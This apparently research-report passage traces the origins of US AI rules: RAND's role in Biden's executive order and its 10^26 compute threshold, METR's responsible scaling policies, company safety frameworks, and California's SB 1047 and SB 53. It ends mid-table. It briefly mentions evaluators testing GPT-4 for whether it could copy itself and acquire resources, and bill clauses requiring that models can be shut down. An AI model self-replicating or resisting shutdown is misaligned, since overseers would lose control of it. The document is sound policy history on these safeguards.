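In October 2023, Matheny told staff at an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed" an executive action due the following week. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* quotes the remark. Matheny is a named insider, and he spoke before anyone outside could have known how much of the order would resemble RAND's proposals. But he was describing RAND's success to its own employees, and "informed" could mean that RAND supplied anything from a background paper to finished text.

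According to Cruz's letter, Politico's Brendan Bordelon reported in December 2023 that Alstott and other RAND personnel had provided "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4. A RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some of the order's provisions.

Cruz wanted to show that RAND had an "outsized role", so his summary of the Politico article might overstate its findings. But he had no reason to invent RAND's more modest reply, which is the most useful part of the evidence. By December, critics were presenting RAND's involvement as a scandal, so RAND had good reason to play down its work, but it still acknowledged contributing to some provisions. Cruz's letter adds little independent support, because its footnotes for these claims lead mainly back to Politico.

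The two accounts may both be true. RAND could have sent a long draft that White House lawyers then rewrote, so "substantial" may describe the draft and "initial" the part that survived. Helping officials with text is fairly ordinary work for RAND, which runs four research centres for the federal government. White House staff may have chosen the policy before asking RAND how to word it.

RAND's involvement in section 4 is documented, but the evidence of its influence on particular clauses is weaker. RAND is a probable source of the idea for the duty to report training runs and clusters, since Matheny had published a closely matching proposal and RAND had access to the drafters. RAND may also have written the wording, but Matheny's one-sentence proposal shares hardly any phrases with the order's long paragraphs, and the drafts that could show more are not public. There is also no evidence that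 RAND kept the duty in the order when others wanted it out.

Cruz asked RAND to respond by 27 September 2024 with a detailed account of its role and the names of everyone who had worked on the order or advised officials about it. A full answer would do more to settle these questions than anything published so far.

The reporting duty counts as a safety advocates' idea only if the definition is broad enough to include RAND, a national security think tank. Matheny and Alstott, who proposed it, were advising on catastrophic risk, and Politico described both as prominent in effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI as a threat to human survival.

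### Funding, fellows and staff on loan

Much of the public argument about the order concerns money and careers. Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave RAND $5.5 million in April 2023 for research on risks from advanced AI. In May it gave another $10 million for biosecurity. Matheny could decide how to spend both grants, according to Politico's October article. Cruz's letter rounded the total to $16 million and described all of it as money for AI risk.

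Open Philanthropy also paid for the first fellows of the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technology specialists in government offices and think tanks. The Washington Examiner reported that Horizon had placed nine fellows with congressional Republicans, six with Democrats, and others at the Defense and Commerce departments and the White House. Commerce later wrote the rules for the order's reporting duty, so a fellow there might have been able to influence them. Neither outlet connects any fellow to a clause of the order.

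In April 2026, the Washington Examiner published *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, based on hiring records it had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. According to the records, Matheny recruited Benjamin Buchanan from Georgetown's CSET to help with AI policy while Matheny was at the White House. Buchanan came on loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets agencies borrow specialists from universities and nonprofits. Georgetown kept paying his salary, and the government reimbursed it each month. Matheny had been CSET's founding director, and Open Philanthropy gave the centre $97 million between 2019 and 2021.

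The records are firsthand evidence of how Buchanan got the job. But Matheny left the White House 16 months before Biden signed the order, and the article links Buchanan most closely to the policy of restricting chip exports to China. Buchanan told the newspaper he had obeyed the law and ethics rules and taken direction only from Biden and his senior aides.

The grants and the loan help to establish access, which makes it easier to believe that a RAND proposal would have reached somebody who could use it. But they don't show who wrote any particular clause, because they all came before the order and the record of them would be the same if White House lawyers had written all of section 4 themselves.

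### The charge of capture

Cruz argued that the order would protect established AI companies from competition, and that RAND had ties to those companies. Matheny sat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, and a RAND researcher, Tasha McCauley, had been on OpenAI's board. Moskovitz had been an early investor in Anthropic. Cruz also presented the order as part of a campaign to censor speech, relying mostly on RAND's separate research on disinformation.

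Critics on the other side of politics had made a version of the competition argument before him. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that only a few companies could cope with a licensing regime, so it "concentrates existing monopolies". Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who co-wrote Biden's earlier Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought the focus on catastrophe would distract Congress from harms AI was already causing.

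RAND replied that it has strict rules to stop funders from influencing its analysis, and that Matheny was a "financially disinterested trustee". Horizon said it does not pursue particular policy goals or select fellows for their views on long-term risk. But an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 said the programme would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, while also valuing ideological diversity. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, disputed the economic argument, saying that rules aimed at the most powerful models put costs on rich companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that smaller rivals escape.

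The disagreement is about whether such rules burden newcomers or established companies more. A licensing requirement can keep a newcomer out of the market, while the order only required companies above its threshold to report information. Any such company would already have been wealthy. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said GPT-4 had cost "much more" than $100 million, and researchers estimate that its training took about a fifth of the order's threshold of 10^26 operations. The competition argument is therefore much stronger against Alstott's licensing plan than against the text Biden signed. The argument against the order would have been stronger if Commerce had later used its power to lower the threshold.

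Safety and security is one of the order's eight guiding principles, and the others include workers' rights, civil rights, consumer protection and privacy, so the order also doesn't fit well with the fear of a narrow focus on catastrophe. RAND may have had considerable influence on Section 4 without having had it on the order as a whole.

### Where 10^26 came from

Matheny's June testimony predates all the proposals for a 10^26 threshold cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, the earliest of which are from September 2023. His own figure of 10^27 came two months before that testimony. The Future Society used 10^26 in September, but as a level above which governments might prohibit development. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), an influential paper by researchers from governance institutes, universities and AI companies, also appeared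 after the testimony, in July.

Two people could plausibly have chosen the threshold of 10^26 operations independently, so a match is weaker evidence of a common source than it would be for an arbitrary number. Critics have often called the threshold arbitrary, as *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) does, but existing models narrowed the choice. GPT-4, the leading model of the time, had taken an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations to train. Anyone who wanted a round number that spared every existing model and caught the next generation would probably have considered 10^26 first.

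RAND was probably a source of the 10^26 threshold. The main evidence is Matheny's request for the same three kinds of report and RAND's acknowledged part in the drafting. The match between the order's number and RAND's is weaker evidence. If, for example, a White House drafter who had never heard of RAND's proposal would have picked 10^26 half the time, and one working from it would almost always have done so, the match would only double the odds that the number came from RAND.

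The threshold is sometimes misreported, which can confuse a search for its origin. ABC News' September 2024 article *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* gives it as 10^26 operations per second, but 10^26 is the total for the whole training run. The order's only per-second figure is 10^20, which applies to computing clusters.

### How the number spread

After October 2023, anyone could take the 10^26 threshold from the order, and some drafters said that they had. Four senators, including Mitt Romney, adopted it in their *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks*, which calls it "the standard identified by Executive Order 14110". Such a clearly documented link is rare in this field.

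Romney had been the senior Republican at Alstott's hearing, where he said the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The senators' plan also included licences before a model's release, the part of Alstott's advice that Biden had left out. That idea may have come from Alstott, but other people, including Altman, were also proposing licences by then.

The threshold of 10^26 operations was already in federal policy when California state senator Scott Wiener put it into SB 1047 in February 2024. Wiener later defended it as a clear way to exempt models that, on current evidence, could not cause critical harm. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, told ABC News that a count of operations was "sort of the best thing we have".

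The Biden administration used the 10^26 threshold again in January 2025, in rules on the export of AI chips and models. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (July 2025) described it as "a standard for additional scrutiny", and both SB 53 and the RAISE Act use it too.

Matheny and Biden aimed the threshold at future systems, and no known model exceeded it when Biden signed the order. About two public models did by April 2025, according to *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), which forecasts between 45 and 148 by the end of 2028.

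### Revocation and the missing records

Commerce proposed a rule on foreign cloud customers in January 2024 and another on developers' reports that September. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. Three days later he ordered a review of everything agencies had done under it, and told them to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his AI policy. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* called the fate of both proposed rules uncertain. In May 2026, Fortune's *Trump's AI policy team is on the cusp of implementing many Biden-era policies* reported that his administration might bring back some of the approach it had rejected.

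The drafts that RAND sent are probably in Biden's White House files, if they survive. The Presidential Records Act lets the public request a former president's records five years after the administration ends, which for Biden is 20 January 2030. Biden could close certain categories, including confidential advice, for up to 12 years, until January 2037. Agencies' files are open to requests now, although officials can withhold internal deliberations. Any correspondence between RAND and the Commerce Department about the reporting rule could therefore come out several years before the White House drafts. RAND is a private organisation and does not have to answer such requests.

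## The duty to write a safety framework: from evaluators and companies into law

Biden's order made companies tell the government about their largest models, but it didn't require them to plan in advance what they would do if one turned out to be dangerous. The duty to write such a plan, called a safety framework, is the main thing that SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code have in common. A state senator, an AI company and a small nonprofit each published a version of this duty within two weeks in September 2023.

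### Three documents in September 2023

The nonprofit was ARC Evals, a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) that tested AI models for dangerous abilities. It is now called METR. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI gave ARC early access so that it could check whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources on its own. This report counts METR as a safety advocate because it advises on catastrophic risk, although it is better known for running tests than for lobbying.

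METR called its idea a responsible scaling policy, where "scaling" means making models more capable. Under such a policy, a company states how capable a model it can safely handle with its current safeguards. It tests for that level while training new models and stops if a model reaches it before the safeguards have improved. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) divides such a policy into limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability.

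One of METR's examples is a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. The company couldn't let anyone use the model, including its own staff, until it had safeguards that reliably stopped users from getting that help. It would also need security strong enough to keep anyone from stealing the model, and would have to avoid building more models with that ability until it had it.

METR hoped to win over people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it was too early to worry, because the policy would halt development only if tests found something dangerous. METR also described voluntary policies as a testbed for later regulation. Several companies would adopt them, outsiders would compare and criticise the results, and regulators could draw on that experience.

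METR published this on 26 September, a week after Anthropic adopted the first such policy, but Anthropic credited ARC with the idea. Anthropic (2023) described its commitments as "in the spirit of" a framework "being developed by Paul Christiano and ARC Evals". Christiano founded ARC. Anthropic's announcement also recognised the ARC Evals team's leadership in "originating and spearheading" the framework.

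This credit deserves weight because a company that adopts something first would usually rather call it its own. An outside origin also made the policy look less self-serving, however, so the credit deserves slightly less weight than it otherwise would. In its post, METR credits Christiano with "much of the intellectual content and design", and thanks Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, and Chris Painter for help with framing and language.

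Anthropic named other sources too, including government proposals in Britain, the EU and the United States. It modelled its "AI safety levels" loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for dangerous pathogens, and it consulted researchers preparing a RAND report on protecting a model's weights, or parameters, when it developed its security measures. Some of its measures also overlapped with promises it and other companies had made to the White House in July 2023. Several of the parts therefore existed already, and METR's main contribution was the plan that connected them, in which a company sets a limit, tests for it and commits to a response beforehand.

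Senator Scott Wiener's version came first, on 13 September, when he introduced SB 294, a forerunner of SB 1047. TIME reported that it was less than three pages long and left the computing threshold blank. It was an intent bill, which announces what legislators plan to do and cannot become law in that form. Wiener's office said in *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation* that the bill would require AI labs to "practice responsible scaling". Companies would have to present plans explaining what risks they tested for, how they would react to warning signs, and when they would consider it dangerous to add unpredictable new capabilities.

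Those plans cover much the same topics as METR's evaluation, response and limits. According to the same press release, ARC "was consulted in the development of the bill". In the release, Christiano said that "requiring such policies" would let California hold labs accountable.

### From one company to twenty

OpenAI (2023) announced in October that it was writing its own policy. It avoided METR's term, "responsible scaling policy", because better algorithms can make a model much more capable without any increase in scale. It also cited as a precedent its joint board with Microsoft, which had reviewed the deployment of GPT-4 and had "some of the features" people associated with such policies.

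OpenAI published the policy in December as its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which recognised other organisations for publishing such policies and linked to METR's post. OpenAI clearly knew of METR's proposal and approved of it, but the acknowledgement doesn't show how much OpenAI borrowed from it.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* followed in May 2024. It thanked METR for "contributing their expertise" and cited METR's post alongside British government guidance and the policies of Anthropic and OpenAI. METR's help is documented in this case, but it was only one of several acknowledged influences.

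Under all three policies, the companies planned to test their models at regular steps in effective compute, which is roughly how much computing power a model would have needed without improvements in training methods. Anthropic tested after every fourfold increase, and designed its tests to trigger while a model was still about a factor of six below the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided triggering them would therefore still be below that level at the next round of tests. Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and OpenAI after every twofold one.

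Anthropic and Google DeepMind also both chose three months as the interval for checking improvements made after the main training. The two companies are unlikely to have arrived independently at a multiple of effective compute, a safety buffer and a three-month check, so Google DeepMind probably took this part from Anthropic, whose policy it cites.

Companies then made a similar promise to governments. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had detailed policies by then.

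The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) committed the companies to set thresholds at which a severe risk became "intolerable" and to explain how they would stay below them. If they couldn't reduce a risk enough, they would not develop or deploy the model. This is very close to METR's proposal, but the governments named no drafter. The idea could have come from METR, from the three companies that already had policies, or from British officials. Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, had already discussed responsible scaling in a speech that METR cited in September 2023.

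Four more companies joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six signatories without a published framework, including Mistral and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

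### The elements compared

METR's 2025 comparison identifies nine common elements, which the table condenses to six. The first column covers the original policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, then gives METR's count for all twelve companies. SB 53 and the RAISE Act share a column because New York's final section on frameworks uses California's language, as Wiley Rein found.

| Element | Company policies | Seoul commitments | SB 53 and final RAISE Act | EU code |
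|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | All three; 9 of 12 in 2025 | Yes, for "intolerable" risks | Yes, chosen by the developer | Yes, as measurable risk tiers |
| Evaluations | All three; 9 of 12 set a timetable | Yes, including before deployment | Yes, against the thresholds | Yes |
| Mitigations | All three; 12 of 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weight security | All three; 11 of 12 | Yes, for unreleased models | Yes, for unreleased models | Yes |
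| Internal governance | Anthropic and OpenAI; 12 of 12 had some form of oversight | Yes, with assigned roles | Yes | Yes |
| Updating | All three; 12 of 12 | Yes, with public reasons | Yes, with a yearly review | Yes |

Most of these rows are weak evidence about where the laws came from, because anyone writing rules for a hazardous industry would probably ask companies to assess their risks, adopt safeguards and put somebody in charge. Requiring companies to set capability thresholds in advance is more unusual. A quarter of the companies had no such thresholds even in 2025, so a drafter who had never heard of METR or Anthropic might well have left them out.

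The wording of SB 53 suggests that it drew more on the companies and the Seoul text than on METR. METR's 2023 post called the danger levels "limits", while Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Seoul text all used "thresholds". SB 53 requires developers to describe how they approach "defining and assessing thresholds" and how they secure "unreleased model weights". The second phrase appears in the Seoul text and in OpenAI's October 2023 statement but not in METR's post. Short technical phrases like these are weak evidence of a source, since many drafters would know them from several places.

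The EU code has stricter requirements for thresholds than California's law. It requires a company to define its risk tiers mainly by what models can do, and to include at least one tier above the model's current level. Anthropic made a similar promise in 2023, to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. That promise may be a source for this part of the code, but the only evidence is the similarity between them.

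METR's proposal also included a stricter commitment, which was to stop under certain conditions. All three early policies and the Seoul text included some version of it. In METR's 2025 count, nine of the twelve companies gave conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. SB 53 doesn't require companies to pause, but it does require them to follow the frameworks they publish, so a pause is legally required only if a company has promised one. The EU code is closer to METR's proposal, because signatories agree to go ahead only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable.

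### Did legislators take up a safety group's idea or existing company practice?

One reading of this history is that a safety group invented the framework, companies adopted it, and legislators took it from the companies. The other is that legislators codified what companies already did, and the safety group hardly mattered.

Senator Scott Wiener's own description sounds like the second. He told NPR (2024) that the large labs had "already committed to doing this testing" and that SB 1047 only asked them to keep their word. His office likewise called the bill's precautions "in line with industry-leading best practices". The Secure AI Project later made much the same argument for SB 53.

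These statements are good evidence that the bills' supporters wanted to make voluntary commitments enforceable, but they do little to help us choose between the two readings, since company practice came just before the law in both. A senator facing opposition from AI companies also had good reason to present the bill as something they had already accepted, wherever he got the idea. And Wiener was talking about testing, some of which companies had promised the White House before METR or Anthropic published anything on responsible scaling.

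The dates are more useful evidence. If legislators had only copied existing practice, the practice should have come first, but no company had published a responsible scaling policy when Wiener introduced SB 294. The simple version of the second reading therefore fails a hoop test, at least for the origin of the idea in California. A more careful version, in which Wiener heard about the idea from a company, might survive. Anthropic must have been working on its policy by then, and Wiener's office said it had consulted experts in industry as well as academia. But even if he did hear about it that way, the idea would trace back to METR by Anthropic's own account.

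The companies' acknowledgements also support the first reading. Anthropic would have had no reason to credit METR with originating the approach if METR had only described what companies were already doing. Google DeepMind gives METR less credit, and OpenAI gives it less still. OpenAI's joint board with Microsoft also suggests that some kind of internal review would have developed anyway.

METR had also described this route in advance, writing in September 2023 that companies' experience with voluntary policies could make later regulation better targeted and more practical. Within eight months three leading companies had policies, and METR later published the comparison it had hoped somebody would make. This sequence is what the first reading predicts, though it doesn't prove that METR caused it.

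METR did write in its post that it had designed these policies for companies to adopt themselves, rather than "for policymakers", which seems to count against this account. But METR revised that paragraph a month after publishing it, because some readers worried that METR was offering voluntary policies as a substitute for regulation. By then Christiano had endorsed a bill to make such policies compulsory.

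Drafts of SB 294, or messages between ARC and Wiener's office from the summer of 2023, could settle who brought "responsible scaling" into the bill, but none appear to be public. TIME wrote that Wiener drafted the bill, but reporters often say that of the legislator who introduces one. For now, METR is the documented source of the idea behind Anthropic's policy and a probable source of the idea that California should require such a policy. METR's own text came out 13 days after the bill, so the second claim rests on ARC's access to Wiener's office and Anthropic's statement that the framework was already in development. The claim that METR wrote SB 53's wording of the duty is unsupported.

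By 2025, it was fair to say that legislators were codifying existing company practice. Five of the six signatories without a framework were based outside the United States, and SB 53's framework duty applies only to companies above its revenue threshold. For most of the companies it was likely to reach, the law made an existing promise binding. But nine of the twelve frameworks came out only after the companies had made that promise to governments in Seoul, so the practice that legislators codified resulted partly from earlier government pressure.

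The Working Group was another possible source by then. In *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, Senator Scott Wiener's office credited it with recommending that companies disclose their safety protocols. The group's report came out 21 months after SB 294, so Wiener can't have first found the idea there, but the report may explain why the duty came back after Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

Later documents are less useful for tracing where provisions came from, because evaluators had begun to borrow from official texts. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), which companies can copy freely, draws mainly on the EU code and only secondarily on METR's own comparison. A passage it shares with the code may therefore have started in the code.

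Anthropic has changed its policy too. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the version in effect since July, is organised around a safety roadmap and published risk reports, with notes on the original safety levels in an appendix. Comparing SB 53 with Anthropic's policy when Newsom signed the bill requires version 2.2, from May 2025, which METR's *Published company policies* lists among the earlier editions.

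## SB 1047: the vetoed California bill that later laws drew on

Wiener's SB 294 was only an outline, so in February 2024 he introduced a full bill, SB 1047. It would have required developers of the largest AI models to write and follow safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and face enforcement by the attorney general if they failed to take reasonable care. The legislature passed it in August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it a month later. It is the closest predecessor of both SB 53 and the original RAISE Act, so a clause in either law may have come from someone who worked on SB 1047.

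### From San Francisco's AI salons to three sponsors

Wiener, who represents San Francisco, seems to have become interested in AI risk there. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose author supported the bill, quotes a New York Times report that Wiener attended "A.I. salons" in 2023 with young researchers, entrepreneurs and activists. The blogger adds that an ex-girlfriend went to Wiener's office to explain AI risk, and heard months later that he had taken it seriously.

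Nathan Calvin worked on the bill for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the lobbying affiliate of the Center for AI Safety. In August 2024 he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that Wiener became interested by talking to people in the city, published SB 294, and then looked for organisations to help turn it into detailed legislation. The Action Fund, Encode Justice (now Encode) and Economic Security California Action became the bill's sponsors. The Action Fund and Encode are safety advocates, while Economic Security California Action is a progressive group concerned mainly with concentrated economic power.

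Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed the bill, thinks the connection is older. He points out in *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047* that Open Philanthropy had given the Center for AI Safety nearly $10 million and had also funded pro-housing groups allied with Wiener. That may help explain why Wiener listened to people from this movement, but housing grants are not evidence of who wrote a clause on AI.

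### Who wrote the text

Accounts of the drafting differ mostly over how much credit Wiener deserves. In *An Open Letter to the AI Community*, Wiener (2024) wrote that "my team and I designed" the bill's framework. Calvin said the sponsors put "additional technical meat on the bones" of Wiener's intentions, and that Wiener was closely involved in the details and wanted to understand and agree with everything. According to Ball, the Center for AI Safety and its director, Dan Hendrycks, drafted the bill "in all but name".

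Calvin's account is the most useful because he took part. But critics were already portraying the bill as the work of a fringe movement, so he and Wiener both had reason to emphasise the senator's role, while Ball had reason to play it down. Ball's main evidence is Calvin's remark that the center set up the Action Fund after inquiries from policymakers, including Wiener. The remark shows that Wiener wanted the group's help, but not how much of the text it wrote. These accounts therefore document the sponsors' part in drafting the bill as a whole, but none ties a particular clause to a named drafter.

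Wiener wrote that he had personally rejected automatic liability for damage, a licence requirement for new models, and a right for members of the public to sue. Calvin said that many people in AI safety wanted licensing or strict liability. A bill written entirely by safety advocates might have included at least one of these, so their absence counts against Ball's version, but only slightly, because the sponsors may have asked for less to get something passed.

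### What the bill contained before the sponsors joined

The 2023 outline is a better guide to where individual ideas came from. Senator Scott Wiener's office announced SB 294 with a description of safety testing and plans, audits, liability for foreseeable harm, identity checks on large cloud customers, and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. If Calvin has the order of events right, Wiener had all of these ideas before he recruited the sponsors. Some could still have come from a safety group, since Wiener's office had consulted ARC.

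By March 2024 the bill had grown considerably. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) describes how the safety duties worked in that version:

1. Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could rule out dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a weapon that causes mass casualties.
2. If it couldn't, it could still train the model, but only with strong cybersecurity, a way to shut the model down, and a written safety and security protocol.
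3. After training, it had to test the model, and it couldn't release it while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

Developers had to certify their compliance, under penalty of perjury, to a new state regulator called the Frontier Model Division. The attorney general could seek penalties of up to 10% of a model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. The bill also required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, protected whistleblowers, and made AI developers and cloud companies publish uniform prices.

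The shutdown requirement, incident reports, whistleblower protection and pricing rules do not appear in Wiener's description of SB 294. They were added while the sponsors were working on the text, but also while Wiener was collecting comments from companies and academics. The sponsors' letters to the committee hint at where the provisions came from. Encode defended testing, cybersecurity and readiness to shut a model down, and the Center for AI Safety wrote about catastrophic risk in general. Economic Security California Action supported the pricing rules, arguing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft control access to computing power and large models.

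These letters show which clauses each group chose to defend, and any sponsor would defend the clauses closest to its mission. The letters are therefore consistent with the common view that the safety groups supplied the safety duties and the economic group supplied the economic ones, but they don't establish it. Without earlier texts that match these clauses, the safety sponsors and Economic Security California Action are only possible sources of the shutdown requirement and the pricing rules, respectively.

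Wiener announced the idea for the identity checks six weeks before Biden's 2023 executive order. But SB 1047 defined a computing cluster almost exactly as the order had, with the same capacity, network speed and odd phrase, "transitively connected". The drafters almost certainly took this definition from the order, as they did the 10^26 threshold.

### Mandatory audits and the Assembly committee

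The March version required developers to conduct audits "as appropriate". The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill but did not sponsor it, wrote that companies "should not be grading their own homework". It asked Wiener either to let the new division audit developers or to require audits by third parties that the division had certified. The Senate committee's staff quoted the letter and suggested that Wiener consider making audits mandatory.

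*SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, set out amendments in June that did almost what the institute had requested. From 2028, developers would need a certificate from an auditor accredited by the division before using or releasing a model. The committee's staff reproduced long passages from the Senate analysis, so they knew it well. The institute is therefore a probable source of the idea of compulsory audits, though the amendment itself is documented as the committee's. The same letter also asked Wiener to remove the $500 million damage threshold for cyberattacks and crimes by autonomous models, but the threshold stayed.

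The committee also acted on complaints from the bill's opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce had argued that nobody could judge a model's abilities before it existed, so the committee deleted the exemption that depended on such a judgement. Open-source developers, who release models for anyone to download and modify, had feared that they would have to be able to shut down other people's copies. In response, the committee limited the shutdown duty, a clause usually credited to safety groups, to copies that the developer controls.

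### Where CalCompute came from

CalCompute was to be a publicly owned computing cluster for researchers, startups and community groups that couldn't afford to train large models. Astral Codex Ten, relying on anonymous supporters of the bill, wrote that Economic Security's national affiliate "came up with the idea" and that somebody made a deal to combine the group's wish list with the safety advocates'.

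The dates count against this story. Wiener's office had already announced CalCompute by name in September 2023, and said that it built on Stanford's proposal for a National Research Cloud. Economic Security might have talked to Wiener before he formally looked for sponsors, but its own statements don't suggest that it invented the plan:

- When Wiener introduced SB 1047, Economic Security California Action's *Landmark CA legislation would create 'public cloud' allowing equitable AI access* (2024) put CalCompute in the headline but applauded Wiener for "spearheading this endeavor".
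- The podcast page for *Will Newsom Veto the AI Safety Bill?* says only that Teri Olle, the group's director, "had a hand in" CalCompute.
- Natalie Foster, president of the related Economic Security Project, called public options "an old idea and a good one" in CalMatters' *If California actually wants to lead on AI* (2025), and compared them to the Postal Service.

CalCompute was popular. Even the Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group that opposed the bill, commended it, and an advocacy group would normally be glad to claim such a proposal. Stanford's proposal is therefore the documented source of the idea, and the claim that Economic Security came up with it is unsupported. Economic Security may have helped with the wording, as Olle's phrase "hand in" suggests.

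Economic Security has a stronger claim to credit for CalCompute surviving the veto. Foster urged lawmakers afterward not to let CalCompute "die on the vine", and the group later sponsored SB 53, which revived it.

### The August 2024 amendments

Wiener amended the bill heavily on 15 August, shortly before the final votes. The table combines the list of amendments in Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* with what he and others said about the reasons for them.

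| Change | Who or what prompted it |
|---|---|
| Abolished the Frontier Model Division | Anthropic's concerns, and a state budget deficit |
| Made developers publish their protocols and audit reports, with redactions | The loss of the division that would have received them |
| Limited civil penalties to violations that cause harm or an imminent risk | Unnamed stakeholders worried about premature enforcement |
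| Replaced "reasonable assurance" of safety with "reasonable care" | No one named; Calvin cites existing liability law |
| Removed the uniform pricing rules | Startups and larger companies |
| Exempted anyone who spends less than $10 million adapting an existing model | Concerns about open-source development |
| Moved CalCompute to the University of California | A promise Wiener had made to the Assembly committee in June |

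Anthropic had sent Wiener a letter offering to support the bill if he changed it. Calvin told 80,000 Hours that Wiener had made "a good fraction" of the changes, though some in a different form. The clearest match is the removal of the Frontier Model Division, because Calvin specifically cited Anthropic's doubts that California could run a new regulator well. The Appropriations Committee also wanted to save money, so Anthropic wasn't the only cause. Kohler (2024), in *All Eyes on Sacramento*, also found that the final bill included some of Anthropic's suggestions, and described the company's eventual position as measured support.

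The bill would originally have had developers send their full safety protocols to the division. Calvin explained that the bill required publication once there was no division to receive them. The duty to publish safety plans, which later became central to SB 53, therefore entered SB 1047 partly because Wiener gave up the division. Companies had also promised in Seoul three months earlier to publish their frameworks, which would have made the change easier to accept.

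Some supporters of regulation disliked the August version. A commentary in Tech Policy Press said that pressure from "the tech and business lobby" had forced Wiener to erase the bill's enforcement mechanisms. This exaggerated the change, because the attorney general could still act against an imminent threat to public safety. But it suggests that companies, not the safety movement, pushed for the weaker enforcement.

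### The votes and the veto

The Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1 on 21 May 2024. In late August the Assembly passed an amended version 49 to 15 and the Senate agreed to it 29 to 9, according to Astral Codex Ten, although other tallies differ by a vote. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message, he supported the aim of making AI safe but objected to regulating only "the most expensive and large-scale models". He argued that this could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone held this view and suspected, on circumstantial evidence, that investors close to Newsom had influenced him. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also focuses on the largest models, so his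 objection can't have been absolute.

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a group of expert advisers. The first he named was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. Any clause that SB 53 took from the advisers' later report may therefore have come partly from a critic of the earlier bill.

### The parts left for reuse

Within days of the veto, both supporters and opponents of SB 1047 were suggesting which parts to keep. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) recommended a mandatory baseline of transparency and saw promise in independent audits. In a passage quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Ball, an opponent of the bill, proposed splitting it into smaller pieces, such as audits, whistleblower protections or transparency requirements.

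Later drafters could take at least six parts from SB 1047:

- A definition of critical harm, which covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or $500 million in damage from cyberattacks or autonomous crimes by a model. The Assembly committee gave it this form by merging two overlapping terms.
- The safety and security protocol, a written plan that developers had to publish and review every year. The idea probably goes back to METR.
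- Incident reporting, with a 72-hour deadline. No one has publicly claimed this clause.
- Whistleblower protection for employees who report violations. AI company employees published a well-known open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", in June 2024, but the clause was already in the March text.
- CalCompute, by then assigned to the University of California.
- Annual independent audits, with penalties for auditors who knowingly misrepresent their findings.

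## California's SB 53: the source of each clause and the edits no one has claimed

After Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener proposed a much smaller bill, SB 53, in early 2025. It kept the two parts of SB 1047 that Wiener considered least controversial, whistleblower protection and the CalCompute public computing cluster. In the podcast interview *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), Wiener said he had planned to consider adding more once the governor's Working Group reported. The group published its final report on 17 June, and by 8 July SB 53 had become a transparency bill for the largest AI developers.

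The public record shows fairly well where the additions to the bill came from, but much less about where the cuts came from. Amendments in late August and early September removed the independent audits, the protection for contractors and the duty to report every theft of a model's weights. Wiener's office would not say who had asked for these changes.

### How the bill grew and shrank

| Version (2025) | Main changes |
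|---|---|
| 27 March | Whistleblower protection and CalCompute only |
| 8 July | Added published safety protocols, transparency reports, incident reports, assessments of models in internal use, and a ban on false statements |
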